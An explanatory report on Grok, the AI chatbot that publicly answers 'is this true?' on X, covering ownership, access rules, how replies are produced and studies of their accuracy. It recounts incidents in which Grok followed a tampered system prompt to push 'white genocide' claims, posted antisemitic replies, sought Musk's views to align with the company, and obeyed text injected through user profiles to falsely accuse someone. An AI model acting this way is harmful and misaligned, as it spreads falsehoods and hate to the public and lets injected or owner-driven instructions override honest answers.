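# Accountability When a Platform's Own AI Publicly Judges Disputed Posts

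## What happens when a platform's AI answers "is this true?"

Grok is an AI chatbot that replies publicly on X, formerly Twitter. A user who doubts a post can tag @grok in a reply and ask whether the post is true. The account often answers in the same thread within minutes. Elon Musk's company SpaceX owns both the chatbot and the network.

One such exchange, in May 2025, concerned a viral video that appeared to show an anaconda several hundred metres long swimming in the Amazon. Grok replied in Portuguese that the video was real. *Fact check* (2025), an article by the German broadcaster DW, reports that the video was AI-generated and that Grok had even identified a ChatGPT watermark in it. A reply like this is a verdict, meaning a public statement by an AI system on whether a claim in a post is true, false or mixed.

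### How a Grok reply differs from other checks

Grok may give much the same answer to the same question in a private chat, but only the person who asked sees it. In a thread, the answer also reaches the post's author, the people arguing underneath and perhaps the person the post is about. X has a second public bot of this kind, AskPerplexity, which the AI search company Perplexity uses to answer questions that tag it. Perplexity does not own X or rank the posts it judges.

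| Kind of check | Who writes it | Who reviews it first | Who sees it | Tie to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private chatbot answer | An AI model | Nobody | The person who asked | Varies |
| AskPerplexity reply | Perplexity's AI | Nobody | Anyone who opens the thread | Outside company |
| Professional fact-check | Journalists or other experts | Usually an editor | The fact-checker's readers, and users of any platform that attaches it | Usually an outside organisation |
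| Community Note | Volunteers on X | Other volunteers, through ratings | Everyone who sees the post, once the note earns "Helpful" status | X runs the system |
| Grok reply | Grok | Nobody | Anyone who opens the thread | Same corporate group |

Speed is Grok's clearest advantage. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied replies from the spring of 2025 and found that the median reply arrived 2.68 minutes after the request. When a post received a displayed Community Note, the first one took a median of 21 hours from the time of posting. In 85.7% of those cases, someone had asked Grok before the note became visible. The 2.68-minute figure slightly overstates Grok's advantage because it is counted from the request, and the median verification request came about six hours after the post.

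Of the 69,157 questioned posts in the sample, 4.9% received a note, counting notes that were never displayed. The rest had no note to confirm or contradict Grok's reply.

As of May 2026, Bobek and colleagues still described X as structurally distinct. Other platforms had built-in assistants too, but most, such as Meta AI on Instagram, answered in private. There were public exceptions. In April 2024, Meta's chatbot reportedly posted in a New York parenting group on Facebook that it had a gifted, disabled child, as DW recounted. But that chatbot was joining a conversation, whereas millions of people summon X's assistant to settle disputes.

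### From open access to a paid feature

Musk's AI company, xAI, launched Grok in November 2023 and opened it to non-paying X users in December 2024. From 7 March 2025, users could also tag Grok in public posts. In *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*, heise online reported that its journalists tried this that afternoon and got no answer to a follow-up question.

Access has changed several times since. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, reports that the feature opened to all users in early August 2025, with tighter, undisclosed limits for people who did not pay. Many non-paying users seem to have had access before then, since only 11 to 13% of the people in the spring 2025 sample had verified accounts, which X now mostly sells. In January 2026, after users had made Grok "undress" photographs of real people, including children, X began allowing only paying subscribers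 to request images by tagging Grok. Gold reported for CNN that other ways to use the same image tools stayed open.

Two months later, X also limited Grok's text replies to paying users. Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026) dates the change to 12 March 2026. From then on, free users who tagged Grok got a notice that the feature was for Premium and Premium+ subscribers, according to Landymore's *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes*. They could still use Grok's private tab on X and its separate website. Moon's *X bundles Premium, Grok and Cursor under a single monthly subscription* (2026) reports that by October the group was selling X Premium, Grok and the coding tool Cursor in a single subscription.

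The paywall limits who can ask Grok a question, but not who can read the answer or be its subject. Under the March rule, a person without a subscription who finds a verdict about themselves in a thread cannot tag Grok there to dispute it.

The question has also become a way to spread fake stories. In September 2026, Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) described a parody account that posted fake New York Post headlines with a caption asking Grok whether the story was real.

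### Who asks, and how many people read the answer

Bobek and colleagues collected Grok replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025 and matched each to the question that prompted it, producing 169,137 pairs. They used another AI model, Google's Gemma 3, to sort the questions by purpose. Requests for information made up 36.6%, and verification questions such as "Is this real?" made up 17.8%. These shares are approximate, since the model's average balanced accuracy was 0.767 against 500 pairs that two research assistants labelled by hand. The two categories are also hard to separate. "Who is in this picture?" counts as a request for information, though the answer may determine whether a post is honest.

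Four in five questions were replies in an existing thread. Politics was the most common topic, at 38%, and about half of the questions were in English.

In the data, 76.8% of people asked Grok only once, and 1.46% asked five times or more. Bobek and colleagues read this as wide but shallow adoption. The first figure probably overstates one-time use because they worked from a sample of replies, and a person who asked ten times could easily appear in it only once.

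The median reply got 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. Mei and colleagues followed 41,735 interactions from August to November 2025. Half of the replies they could still find after 48 hours had 20 views or fewer, while the posts at the top of the same threads had a median of 39,304 views.

The verdicts matter because there are so many of them. Mei and colleagues counted 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last seven days of August 2025. That week was a peak, and it included a marketing video from Grok's account that drew more than 78 million views. Their hourly average over the three months works out to 3.9 million posts a week. Grok answered about 62% of the calls, or some 314,000 a day, and Mei and colleagues classed 21.7% of the interactions they sampled as fact-checking. Those figures imply roughly 68,000 fact-checking replies a day. The mean reply had 147 views, far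 above the median, because a few replies were seen by many people. If fact-checking replies get as many views as the average reply, people saw them about ten million times a day.

X told a UK parliamentary committee that 705,555 posts had a Community Note in all of 2025. At the autumn rate, Grok produced that many fact-checking replies in under eleven days, although many of those replies will have been about the same posts.

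These numbers all predate the paywall, and the volume of requests may well be lower now. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) wrote that tens of thousands of X users were asking Grok for a fact-check every day. The article also introduced a public tracker of the posts they asked about, built on a method by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand. It appeared on 11 March 2026, one day before X restricted the feature.

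People in these threads often want Grok to give a ruling. Mei and colleagues sorted the interactions into ten social roles. In the role they call "truth arbiter", users who disagree about a fact ask the chatbot to decide who is right. They saw users submit rumours, including one that Donald Trump had died in office. The "advocate" role, in which a user wants Grok to back their existing position in front of an opponent, was even more common.

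### Who owns X and Grok

xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), dated January, still described the company as "a separate company from X Corp". xAI acquired X's parent company on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock market listing. SpaceX accounts for both deals as transactions between entities under common control, so Musk controlled both sides of each deal before the companies merged.

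SpaceX shares began trading on 12 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). But outside shareholders have little leverage over any of this. SpaceX said in its filing that it expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the offering, enough to control the election of the whole board.

The names have changed even faster than the ownership. xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reports that Musk announced another new name, SpaceXSI, in October, after President Trump called for replacing the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence".

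Underneath the brands are three legal entities that matter here:

- SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, a Nevada company, provides Grok through its own app and website.
- X Corp., with its address in Bastrop, Texas, is the contracting company for X outside Europe.
- X Internet Unlimited Company, in Dublin, is the contracting company for X in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the EFTA states (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland).

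X sets out the split between Texas and Dublin in its developer agreement. ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*, a machine-written summary of X's user terms of 9 October 2026, gives the same split for ordinary users. X told the UK committee that the Dublin company's board was ultimately responsible for compliance.

The name Grok alone does not show which of these companies is responsible for a given public reply. SpaceXSI, the Nevada company, excludes Grok on X from its *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 27 October, and refers users to X's terms. A user in Lyon who tags Grok therefore does so under an agreement with the Dublin company, while the model comes from the group's AI business in the United States. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined the legal and technical ties and concluded that Grok comes in three variants, each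 either part of X's own service or a system related to it.

### Accountability, and why this arrangement strains it

A host is a service that stores content supplied by its users. X is the host of the disputed post, and it is also the platform because it ranks the post and decides how widely it is shown. The operator is the company that runs the AI account that publishes the verdict. Intermediary liability means the rules on when a service is legally responsible for content that others supplied. Lawmakers wrote those rules for hosts, and it is disputed whether they protect a company whose own chatbot generated the text.

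Accountability is broader than liability. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined it in a 2007 article in the European Law Journal as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament or a professional body. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. On this definition, a company can publish a great deal about its system and still be unaccountable if nobody in particular is entitled to question it.

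A thread on X can look like such a forum, but its users have no power to make a company explain itself. Users tell Grok that it is wrong, and Mei and colleagues saw it apologise and change its answer in some cases and repeat its factual claims in others. Some users questioned it in public about X's moderation decisions. But the actor, in Bovens's sense, has to be one of the companies, because a chatbot faces no consequences and its apology does not commit anyone to anything. SpaceXSI warns in the terms for its standalone service that Grok may produce output that "does not represent SpaceXSI's views".

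The companies, meanwhile, fill every other role. The same group hosts the post, ranks it and earns advertising and subscription money from the attention it draws. It also writes the verdict and decides whether anyone corrects it. A newspaper controls its own corrections too, but it seldom owns the place where the claim it is checking is spreading widely. This concentration has an advantage, because a single owner has the power to delete the wrong reply, label the post and change the model. With an outside bot like AskPerplexity, the platform and the bot's operator can each blame the other. Some of the correcting so far has been informal. Mantzarlis noted that by March 2026, X's head of product was correcting Grok in public posts.

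## How a verdict is produced and who controls each step

When someone tags Grok, software gathers the thread, searches for relevant material, adds standing instructions and sends all of it to a language model. The model's answer then goes out as a post. Companies in the SpaceX group run every step, but much of the input comes from other people.

| Step | Who can change the result | What record outsiders have |
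|---|---|---|
| Tag and thread | The person asking, the post's author, anyone else in the thread | The public posts, until someone deletes them |
| Search of the web and X | The operator, and anyone whose pages or posts the search finds | Links, if the reply gives any |
| System prompt | The operator's staff | A public repository, which may differ from the version in use |
| Generation | The operator, through its choice of model and settings | The text of the reply |
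| Publication | The operator and the platform | The post and its time, until deletion |
| Ranking | The platform, and users through their reactions | Part of the code, without the values in use |
| Screenshots and reuse | Anyone | Copies, which can outlast the original |

The companies may keep much fuller logs than this.

### From the tag to the answer

The meaning of "Is this true?" depends on its context. Bobek and colleagues separate three posts in a typical exchange: the user's request, the post it directly answers and the root post that began the thread. A user who tags Grok under somebody's comment is formally asking about the comment, even if the doubtful claim is in the viral post further up. The software has to give the model enough of the thread to work out which claim the user means, and strangers wrote most of that text. The context can also extend beyond the thread. The software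 developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, reproduced a screenshot of instructions that list user profiles and uploaded images among the things Grok can analyse.

The platform decides whose tag gets an answer. X put the feature behind its paywall in March 2026, though *Fact-check? True!* (Wack and Warren, 2026) described the limit in October as applying at times of high demand.

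The next step is retrieval. A model's training ends at some date, so to judge a claim about today's news it depends on what a search of the web and X returns. The operator controls how that search works, but anyone can publish something for it to find. In a July 2025 statement quoted by Willison, xAI said that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". Readers can seldom retrace such a search, since only 30.4% of the answers that Wack and Warren examined named a source or gave a link.

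The software also adds the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator writes and the model receives before every request. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) explain in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that these instructions take precedence over what a user types, and that a company can edit them instantly, without retraining the model. The prompt for the @grok bot included the sentence "You are extremely skeptical" when xAI first published it in May 2025, as The Verge reported in *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* (2025). Much of a system prompt is more routine. The Grok 4 prompt that *Don't Change My View* (2025) reprints has a good deal about subscription plans, along with a line on politics that lets the model disregard a user's demand for a partisan answer and look for "a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint".

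The model then generates the reply using its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Nobody can find a policy on disputed claims by inspecting these numbers. The operator chooses which model answers and can replace it at any time.

### After the reply appears

After a reply is public, the operator can still delete it or stop the account from answering, and it has done both.

Ranking then affects how many people see the disputed post and the verdict beneath it. X has published parts of its ranking code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the September 2025 version backwards from the finished timeline to its inputs and found 13 places where the running code depends on a model, list or setting that X left out. For instance, all 30 weights that set how much each kind of engagement counts have a published default of zero.

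The default values in the code suggest that a Grok reply has limited reach on its own. In the For You feed, the code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow its author, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply. A Grok reply would therefore keep about 56% of its score for anyone who does not follow @grok. X may use different values in production.

Grok also has a role in ranking posts. When X switches the feature on, Grok attaches 13 annotations to each post, including whether it is spam, whether it is "low quality" and which way it leans politically. Filters and the ranking model use some of these annotations. X's programmers noted in the code that the political label does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this, but they also found no definition of the labels. Grok may therefore have judged a post out of users'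 sight before any of them asks for a verdict.

X published a rewritten ranking system in January 2026, which Bekavac and Mayer did not audit. According to VentureBeat, the release omitted the constants that set the value of a like or a reply. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from a German media research institute, argues that the newer code is less transparent than it looks, because preferences that programmers once wrote into the code are now contained in a trained model. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found a component named Grox that produces scores for ranking replies. If those scores cover replies from @grok, the group's software helps determine how prominently the group's own verdict appears.

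The companies lose control of a verdict once someone screenshots it. Deleting the original does not remove the copies, and a correction posted in the thread does not reach people who see only the image. Bekavac and Mayer noticed that one of X's ranking models, which is off by default, counts screenshots as positive engagement.

Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, also cites Grok's replies as sources. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared its citations with Wikipedia's and found that Grokipedia cited the @grok account 232 times, while Wikipedia never did. Grokipedia also had 1,050 citations to Grok conversations that users had shared. In one conversation, a user asked for "some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, and a claim from Grok's answer appeared in the opening of his Grokipedia article. A reader who sees the claim there may mistake it for independent confirmation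 of Grok's answer.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Some of the variation is due to chance. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Suppose the model would answer "true" to a borderline claim in 70% of runs and "false" in 30%. Two people who ask the same question would then get conflicting verdicts 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). An operator can turn the randomness down so that the model nearly always gives the likelier answer. This makes the verdicts more consistent, but if the likelier answer is wrong, nearly everyone who asks will get the wrong verdict.

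The search results also change over time. A request made ten minutes after a video appears may return only other people's posts about it, while the same request a day later may return a professional fact-check.

The wording of a question can affect the answer in unexpected ways. xAI said in its July 2025 statement that the question "What do you think?" led Grok 4 to reason that, as an AI, it had no opinion, and then to search for what xAI or Musk might have said, to align itself with the company. According to The Decoder, the model's visible reasoning included a search for Musk's views when it was asked about US immigration policy, but not when it was asked about the best type of mango. Answers about a single image can also vary. DW asked Grok for the date, place and origin of an AI-generated picture of a burning aircraft hangar, and Grok linked it to real incidents in Salisbury, Denver and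 Ho Chi Minh City.

Model updates can also change how the bot answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) put the same conversations about abortion to Grok 3 in February 2026 and to Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the opening question and to the first message pressing it for a view. Grok 4.3 was more willing to answer conservatives, and the content of its answers had also changed. An outsider cannot tell whether xAI intended this. The study also found that Grok's answers about guns followed the views on abortion that the user had revealed, which was true of no other system tested. These were questions of opinion, and factual verdicts may change less easily, but the result is still a concern for a bot that people ask to settle arguments.

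All this makes an error hard to reconstruct, because an investigator would need the thread as it stood at the time, the search results, the exact prompt, and the model version and settings. Only the thread is public, and posts in it can become unavailable. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 verification requests from January and February 2026. By August, 11.5% of the posts that users had asked about were no longer available. The researchers recovered Grok's answers to 75.3% of the requests, but some of the others were missing because of how they collected the data, not because the answers had disappeared.

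Asking Grok again does little to explain a wrong verdict. If it gets the claim right the second time, the first error may have been chance, or someone may have changed the prompt, the operator may have installed a new model, or better sources may have appeared. Bekavac and Mayer found the same problem with Grok's ranking labels. X generates each label once and stores it, but an auditor who re-runs the model on the same post may get a different label. They argue that even releasing the prompts and weights would not make the path from input to decision reproducible.

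Running a setup repeatedly can at least provide an estimate of how often it goes wrong, but this requires the original setup, which only the operator could have kept.

### Instructions that changed public answers

In February 2025, users reading Grok's system prompt found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had made it without asking anyone. xAI reversed the change. The instruction excluded evidence at the retrieval step, so an affected answer could still have looked well reasoned.

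A far more conspicuous case followed at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when someone altered the @grok bot's prompt. For several hours, the bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* adds that someone then deleted many of the replies. xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". It admitted that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports, and promised extra checks.

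This explanation comes only from xAI. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Even if the explanation is true, someone was able to change what Grok told the public, in the middle of the night and without the approval that xAI's rules required.

The next push to change Grok's answers was authorized. In June 2025, a user complained about a Grok reply stating that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On 21 June, he asked users to post "divisive facts" for training Grok, which he described as politically incorrect but factually true. By 6 July, the published prompt included an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically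 incorrect", provided they were well substantiated.

According to The Decoder, The New York Times later tested the effect of such edits by putting 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's programming interface, repeating them with prompts from different dates. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". With the July prompt, it took a position. The newspaper concluded that xAI had pushed Grok's answers to the right. The test is a good one because it keeps the questions the same and varies the instructions. It cannot prove that Musk's complaint produced the new line, but the sequence strongly suggests that he kept his promise.

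On 8 July, Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. In one reply, to a user who had asked it to identify a person in a screenshot, Grok gave a name and accused the woman of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, according to Maginative (2025). Many people blamed the "politically incorrect" line, and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the behaviour appeared to stem from that weekend's update. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI instead attributed it to a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, which had brought back a set of discarded instructions that stayed live for 16 hours.

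Some of those instructions look harmless. One told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and another told it to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these led Grok to follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused. Even with complete access, xAI could not identify the responsible lines just by reading the instructions. It had to run "multiple ablations and experiments", meaning that it removed pieces of the instructions and watched how the answers changed.

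The clearest case from 2026 involved text written by users rather than the company. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) describes how, in August, people manipulated Grok into falsely accusing Musk of a crime and calling for his assassination. The bot had repeated inflammatory text from user profiles. In a prompt injection, a model follows text as an instruction when it should treat it only as material. A profile is a convenient place to hide such text because people reading the thread may never open it.

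The label "prompt-injection glitch" came from Grok. In a similar case that same week, some users of Grok's separate website received pages of gibberish. Sizov (2026), in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*, a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report, notes that xAI did not answer a request for comment, while the @grok account told users the fault was rare and temporary. xAI's staff had used the same account for their apology in July 2025. Readers therefore cannot easily tell whether an explanation posted there comes from an employee who investigated the fault or is a plausible sentence generated by the model.

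### What a published prompt reveals

After the May 2025 episode, xAI put its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a repository it describes as holding the prompts for its chat assistant and the @grok bot. When The Verge checked the major AI companies, it found that only xAI and Anthropic published their prompts.

Users caught the February instruction because they could read the prompt, and the New York Times needed dated versions to run its comparison. The repository also shows some reversals. Neumann and colleagues list the changes to the @grok prompt in one week of July 2025. xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line on 9 July, then on 12 July added a line that again allowed politically incorrect responses if they were well substantiated. On 15 July it told Grok that its answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions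 of Grok.

But the repository does not prove what the bot was running at a given moment. One of the lines that xAI blamed for the July replies described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison looked for it in the history of the published prompts and it was not there. This is the most serious known defect in the record, because xAI itself said the missing line was a cause of the failure. Willison also noted that xAI updated the repository by hand, and suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

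Publishing a complete and current prompt would still leave most of the process hidden, including the model's weights and training data, the rules its search uses to rank sources, and any unpublished filters. For example, Grok 4 tended to look up Musk's opinions, although the official prompt did not tell it to and asked for sources "representing all parties and stakeholders". Musk described the prompt's limits on 12 July 2025. After several hours of trying to correct Grok with it, he wrote that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the underlying model, and promised that the next one would be much better.

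A record of the individual reply would be more useful for investigating a single wrong verdict than a public archive of instructions. Bekavac and Mayer reach a similar conclusion about Grok's ranking labels, saying that auditors will need both the prompts and the stored outputs. For a verdict, the equivalent record would contain the thread as the model received it, the pages and posts the search returned, the full prompt and the model version. It could stay confidential until someone entitled to see it requested it, and it would still exist after the public reply was deleted.

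## How often the verdicts are wrong, and what they do to readers

Nobody outside the SpaceX group has a full record of Grok's verdicts, so researchers estimate how often they are wrong from samples. They take posts that users have asked about, have people judge the same posts and compare the answers. Renault, Mosleh, Lin, Pennycook and Rand have the largest collection of requests. The September 2026 version of their study, *Fact-checking using AI*, counts 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025.

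### Grok against professional fact-checkers

Wack and Warren hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. With so few posts, a difference of 1.4 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Grok did worse in an earlier version of the study. In February, *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) reported on a sample of 100 posts. The Grok bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and the Perplexity bot 57.7%, both significantly below the 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers. The gap between Grok's agreement rate and the fact-checkers' own shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4 in the later version. More than half of that change occurred because the fact-checkers agreed with each other less often.

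These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, so they do not mean that Grok is wrong 42% of the time. A fact-checker can be wrong too, and two careful people may rate the same exaggerated post "false" and "partly true". A simplified calculation shows roughly how much agreement and accuracy can differ. Suppose every post is either true or false, and raters make their mistakes independently. Two fact-checkers who are each right with probability p will both be right or both be wrong, and therefore agree, with probability p² + (1 − p)². For this to equal 59.3%, p must be about 72%. A bot that agreed with such a fact-checker 57.9% of the time would be right about 68% of the time.

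That 68% doesn't measure Grok's accuracy, because many posts are partly true and raters who read the same news tend to make the same mistakes. But the low agreement among professionals shows that many of these posts are hard to rate, and that one fact-checker's opinion is an unreliable standard for marking a bot right or wrong.

The February version also found that the Grok models behind the bot, when used through xAI's programming interface (API), agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot on X did. They did so about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. A good score in a test of the model may therefore overstate how well the account that people tag performs.

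### When two bots judge the same post

When Grok and Perplexity both rated a post, they gave it the same rating 52.6% of the time, according to the February version. In 13.6% of cases, one bot called the post true and the other called it false.

The contradictions give a rough minimum error rate without relying on a human judge. If one bot calls a claim true and the other calls it false, one of them must be wrong, so at least 6.8% of their combined verdicts on these posts are wrong. The true rate is higher if both bots sometimes make the same mistake, but it could be lower if they sometimes judged different claims within one post. Posts that people put to both bots may also be more contentious than most.

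The two bots can make the same mistake. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a false rumour spread that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran. The monitoring company NewsGuard found that both bots told users it was true, as The New Arab reports in *AI chatbot Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran conflict*. A user who had asked the second bot to check the first would have become more confident that the rumour was true.

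In a newer comparison, Wack and Warren used Perplexity's search model, Sonar, to check posts that Grok had judged in January and February 2026. When Sonar reached a verdict, it matched Grok's for 84.2% of the posts Grok had rated true and 79.8% of those it had rated false. These rates are much higher than the earlier 52.6%, but this test made agreement easier because it covered only whether a post's central claim was accurate and left out posts Sonar could not resolve. Among the posts that received mixed verdicts from Grok, Sonar rated the central claim accurate in 100 of the 167 cases it could resolve, so Grok's mixed replies may often have cast doubt on posts that were basically right.

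It can be unclear what Grok's verdict is. Two people sorted 100 of the replies into true, false, mixed and declined, and they agreed on 84%. When both thought Grok had given a clear true or false, they almost never differed about which, so they disagreed mostly about whether it had given a clear answer.

### What a small error rate would add up to

If 5% of the answers were wrong, the 1,555,275 requests would have produced about 78,000 wrong answers in eight months, or roughly 320 a day. The 5% rate is hypothetical, since nobody has measured it, and it is lower than the 6.8% that the contradictions between the bots suggest.

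The calculation also assumes that every request got an answer. At the 62% response rate that Mei and colleagues found, the total would fall to about 48,000 wrong answers, or 200 a day. Most would have had a small audience, since the median reply in Bobek and colleagues' data got only 44 impressions.

An average like this also doesn't show how unevenly the errors are distributed. A bot could be right about nearly every settled question and still be wrong in a third of its replies about one viral video, which is close to what happened in June 2025.

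### Breaking news and images

In the first days of that war, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport drew more than 6.8 million views on X. Its uploader insisted it was real and challenged people to ask Grok, which contradicted him. Other users still tagged Grok under the post 353 times, and it replied 312 times.

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) compared these replies. DFRLab is a research group at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Another 3% accepted the damage but placed it at a different airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the destruction within the same minute. Its replies also said the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

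The note first appeared in a screenshot taken at 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing it at 2:40. Grok went on to cite it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although a few replies still called the footage real. Most of the improvement seems to have come from other people's work, since Grok could now find a written answer but had no better view of the video.

DFRLab also found cases where Grok was consistent. A post that began as an April Fool's joke claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies, Grok kept saying that it could not verify this. But it told some users that an account with an official-sounding name was "the official account of Iran's military" and told others that the account was not official.

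Fresh news is much harder to judge because the bot depends on its search results, which may contain little but rumour in the first hours. Wack told NPR that, in his research, AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

True reports can mislead a chatbot as well. Another AI-generated video from June 2025 showed buildings collapsing after a supposed Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. Grok relied on coverage from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN to say that the video appeared to be real. Those outlets were right that Iran was striking Israel, but Grok had used their coverage to check whether such an event was plausible, when the user wanted to know whether the footage showed it.

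An old video with a new caption is also hard to check, because every frame is real and there is no sign of forgery. To expose it, someone has to find the original or match the streets and buildings to a place. A text search for "fire in Tel Aviv" will return reports of fires there, whatever the video shows.

Grok made more of the same errors during the 2026 war, which began with a US and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February. A ceasefire took effect on 8 April. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation*, by the Persian-language fact-checking service Factnameh, reviewed Grok's replies and found that Grok gave wrong times and places for footage, struggled to recognise AI-generated material and answered inconsistently in Persian and English.

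Factnameh's parent organisation, ASL19, later examined the replies in which Grok had used Factnameh's work. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted three mentions on the day before the war, 147 on the day it began and 214 on the next. By the ceasefire, there had been 560, in 17 languages. Many concerned a missile strike that killed 160 children and five staff members at a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Some posts claimed that genuine footage from the school came from older attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to Minab, and Grok passed the finding on to users who asked.

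These replies were useful, since a wrong verdict would have dismissed evidence of real deaths. They don't show how often Grok was right during the war, because ASL19 selected replies that mentioned a fact-checker. They do suggest that Grok can spread good fact-checking quickly once someone has done it. Some fact-checkers make their work hard to use this way. In a global survey cited by ASL19, 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked AI crawlers and another 22.6% did not know whether they did.

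The British charity Full Fact tested how AI models judge claims before anyone has published a fact-check. From February 2026, its reporters put neutral questions about a claim to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models shortly before publishing articles about it. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, six of them after the articles came out. Grok made 26 of the 39, some of which other models also made. It accepted a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as real and mistook a fire near Glasgow Central Station for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. Twenty of the 23 errors Grok made before publication concerned pictures or video.

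Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so these numbers cannot give an error rate. It also chose claims that it was about to debunk, many of them visual. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files. This matters because a model that cannot open the link can only infer what the picture shows from the words around it. X did not respond to Full Fact.

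Grok's answers usually improved after a fact check was published, but not always. Grok first attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, a false quotation that the UK had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok dropped the quotation but wrongly said that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

### Newer models on news questions

Grok-3, the model in the fact-checker comparison, is now well out of date. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, five of them newer than Grok-3, on each day's BBC News stories for two weeks. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, adds results for questions that contained a false detail.

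Other tests focused on politics. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists worked with NewsGuard to question six chatbots about falsehoods that Russia, China and Iran had spread. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). An older NewsGuard audit (2025) covered ten chatbots.

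| Test | Systems and date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Ten chatbots, including Grok and ChatGPT-5, August 2025 | Questions about false news claims | Repeated the falsehood in 35% of answers |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Grok 4 with web search, February 2026 | Five-option questions on same-day news | 95.0% right |
| Stanford HAI | Grok 4 with web search, four days of news | Similar questions with one false detail added | 70.0% right |
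| Bloomberg, on Forum AI | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, published May 2026 | Questions about elections | Nearly 36% of answers had a factual error |
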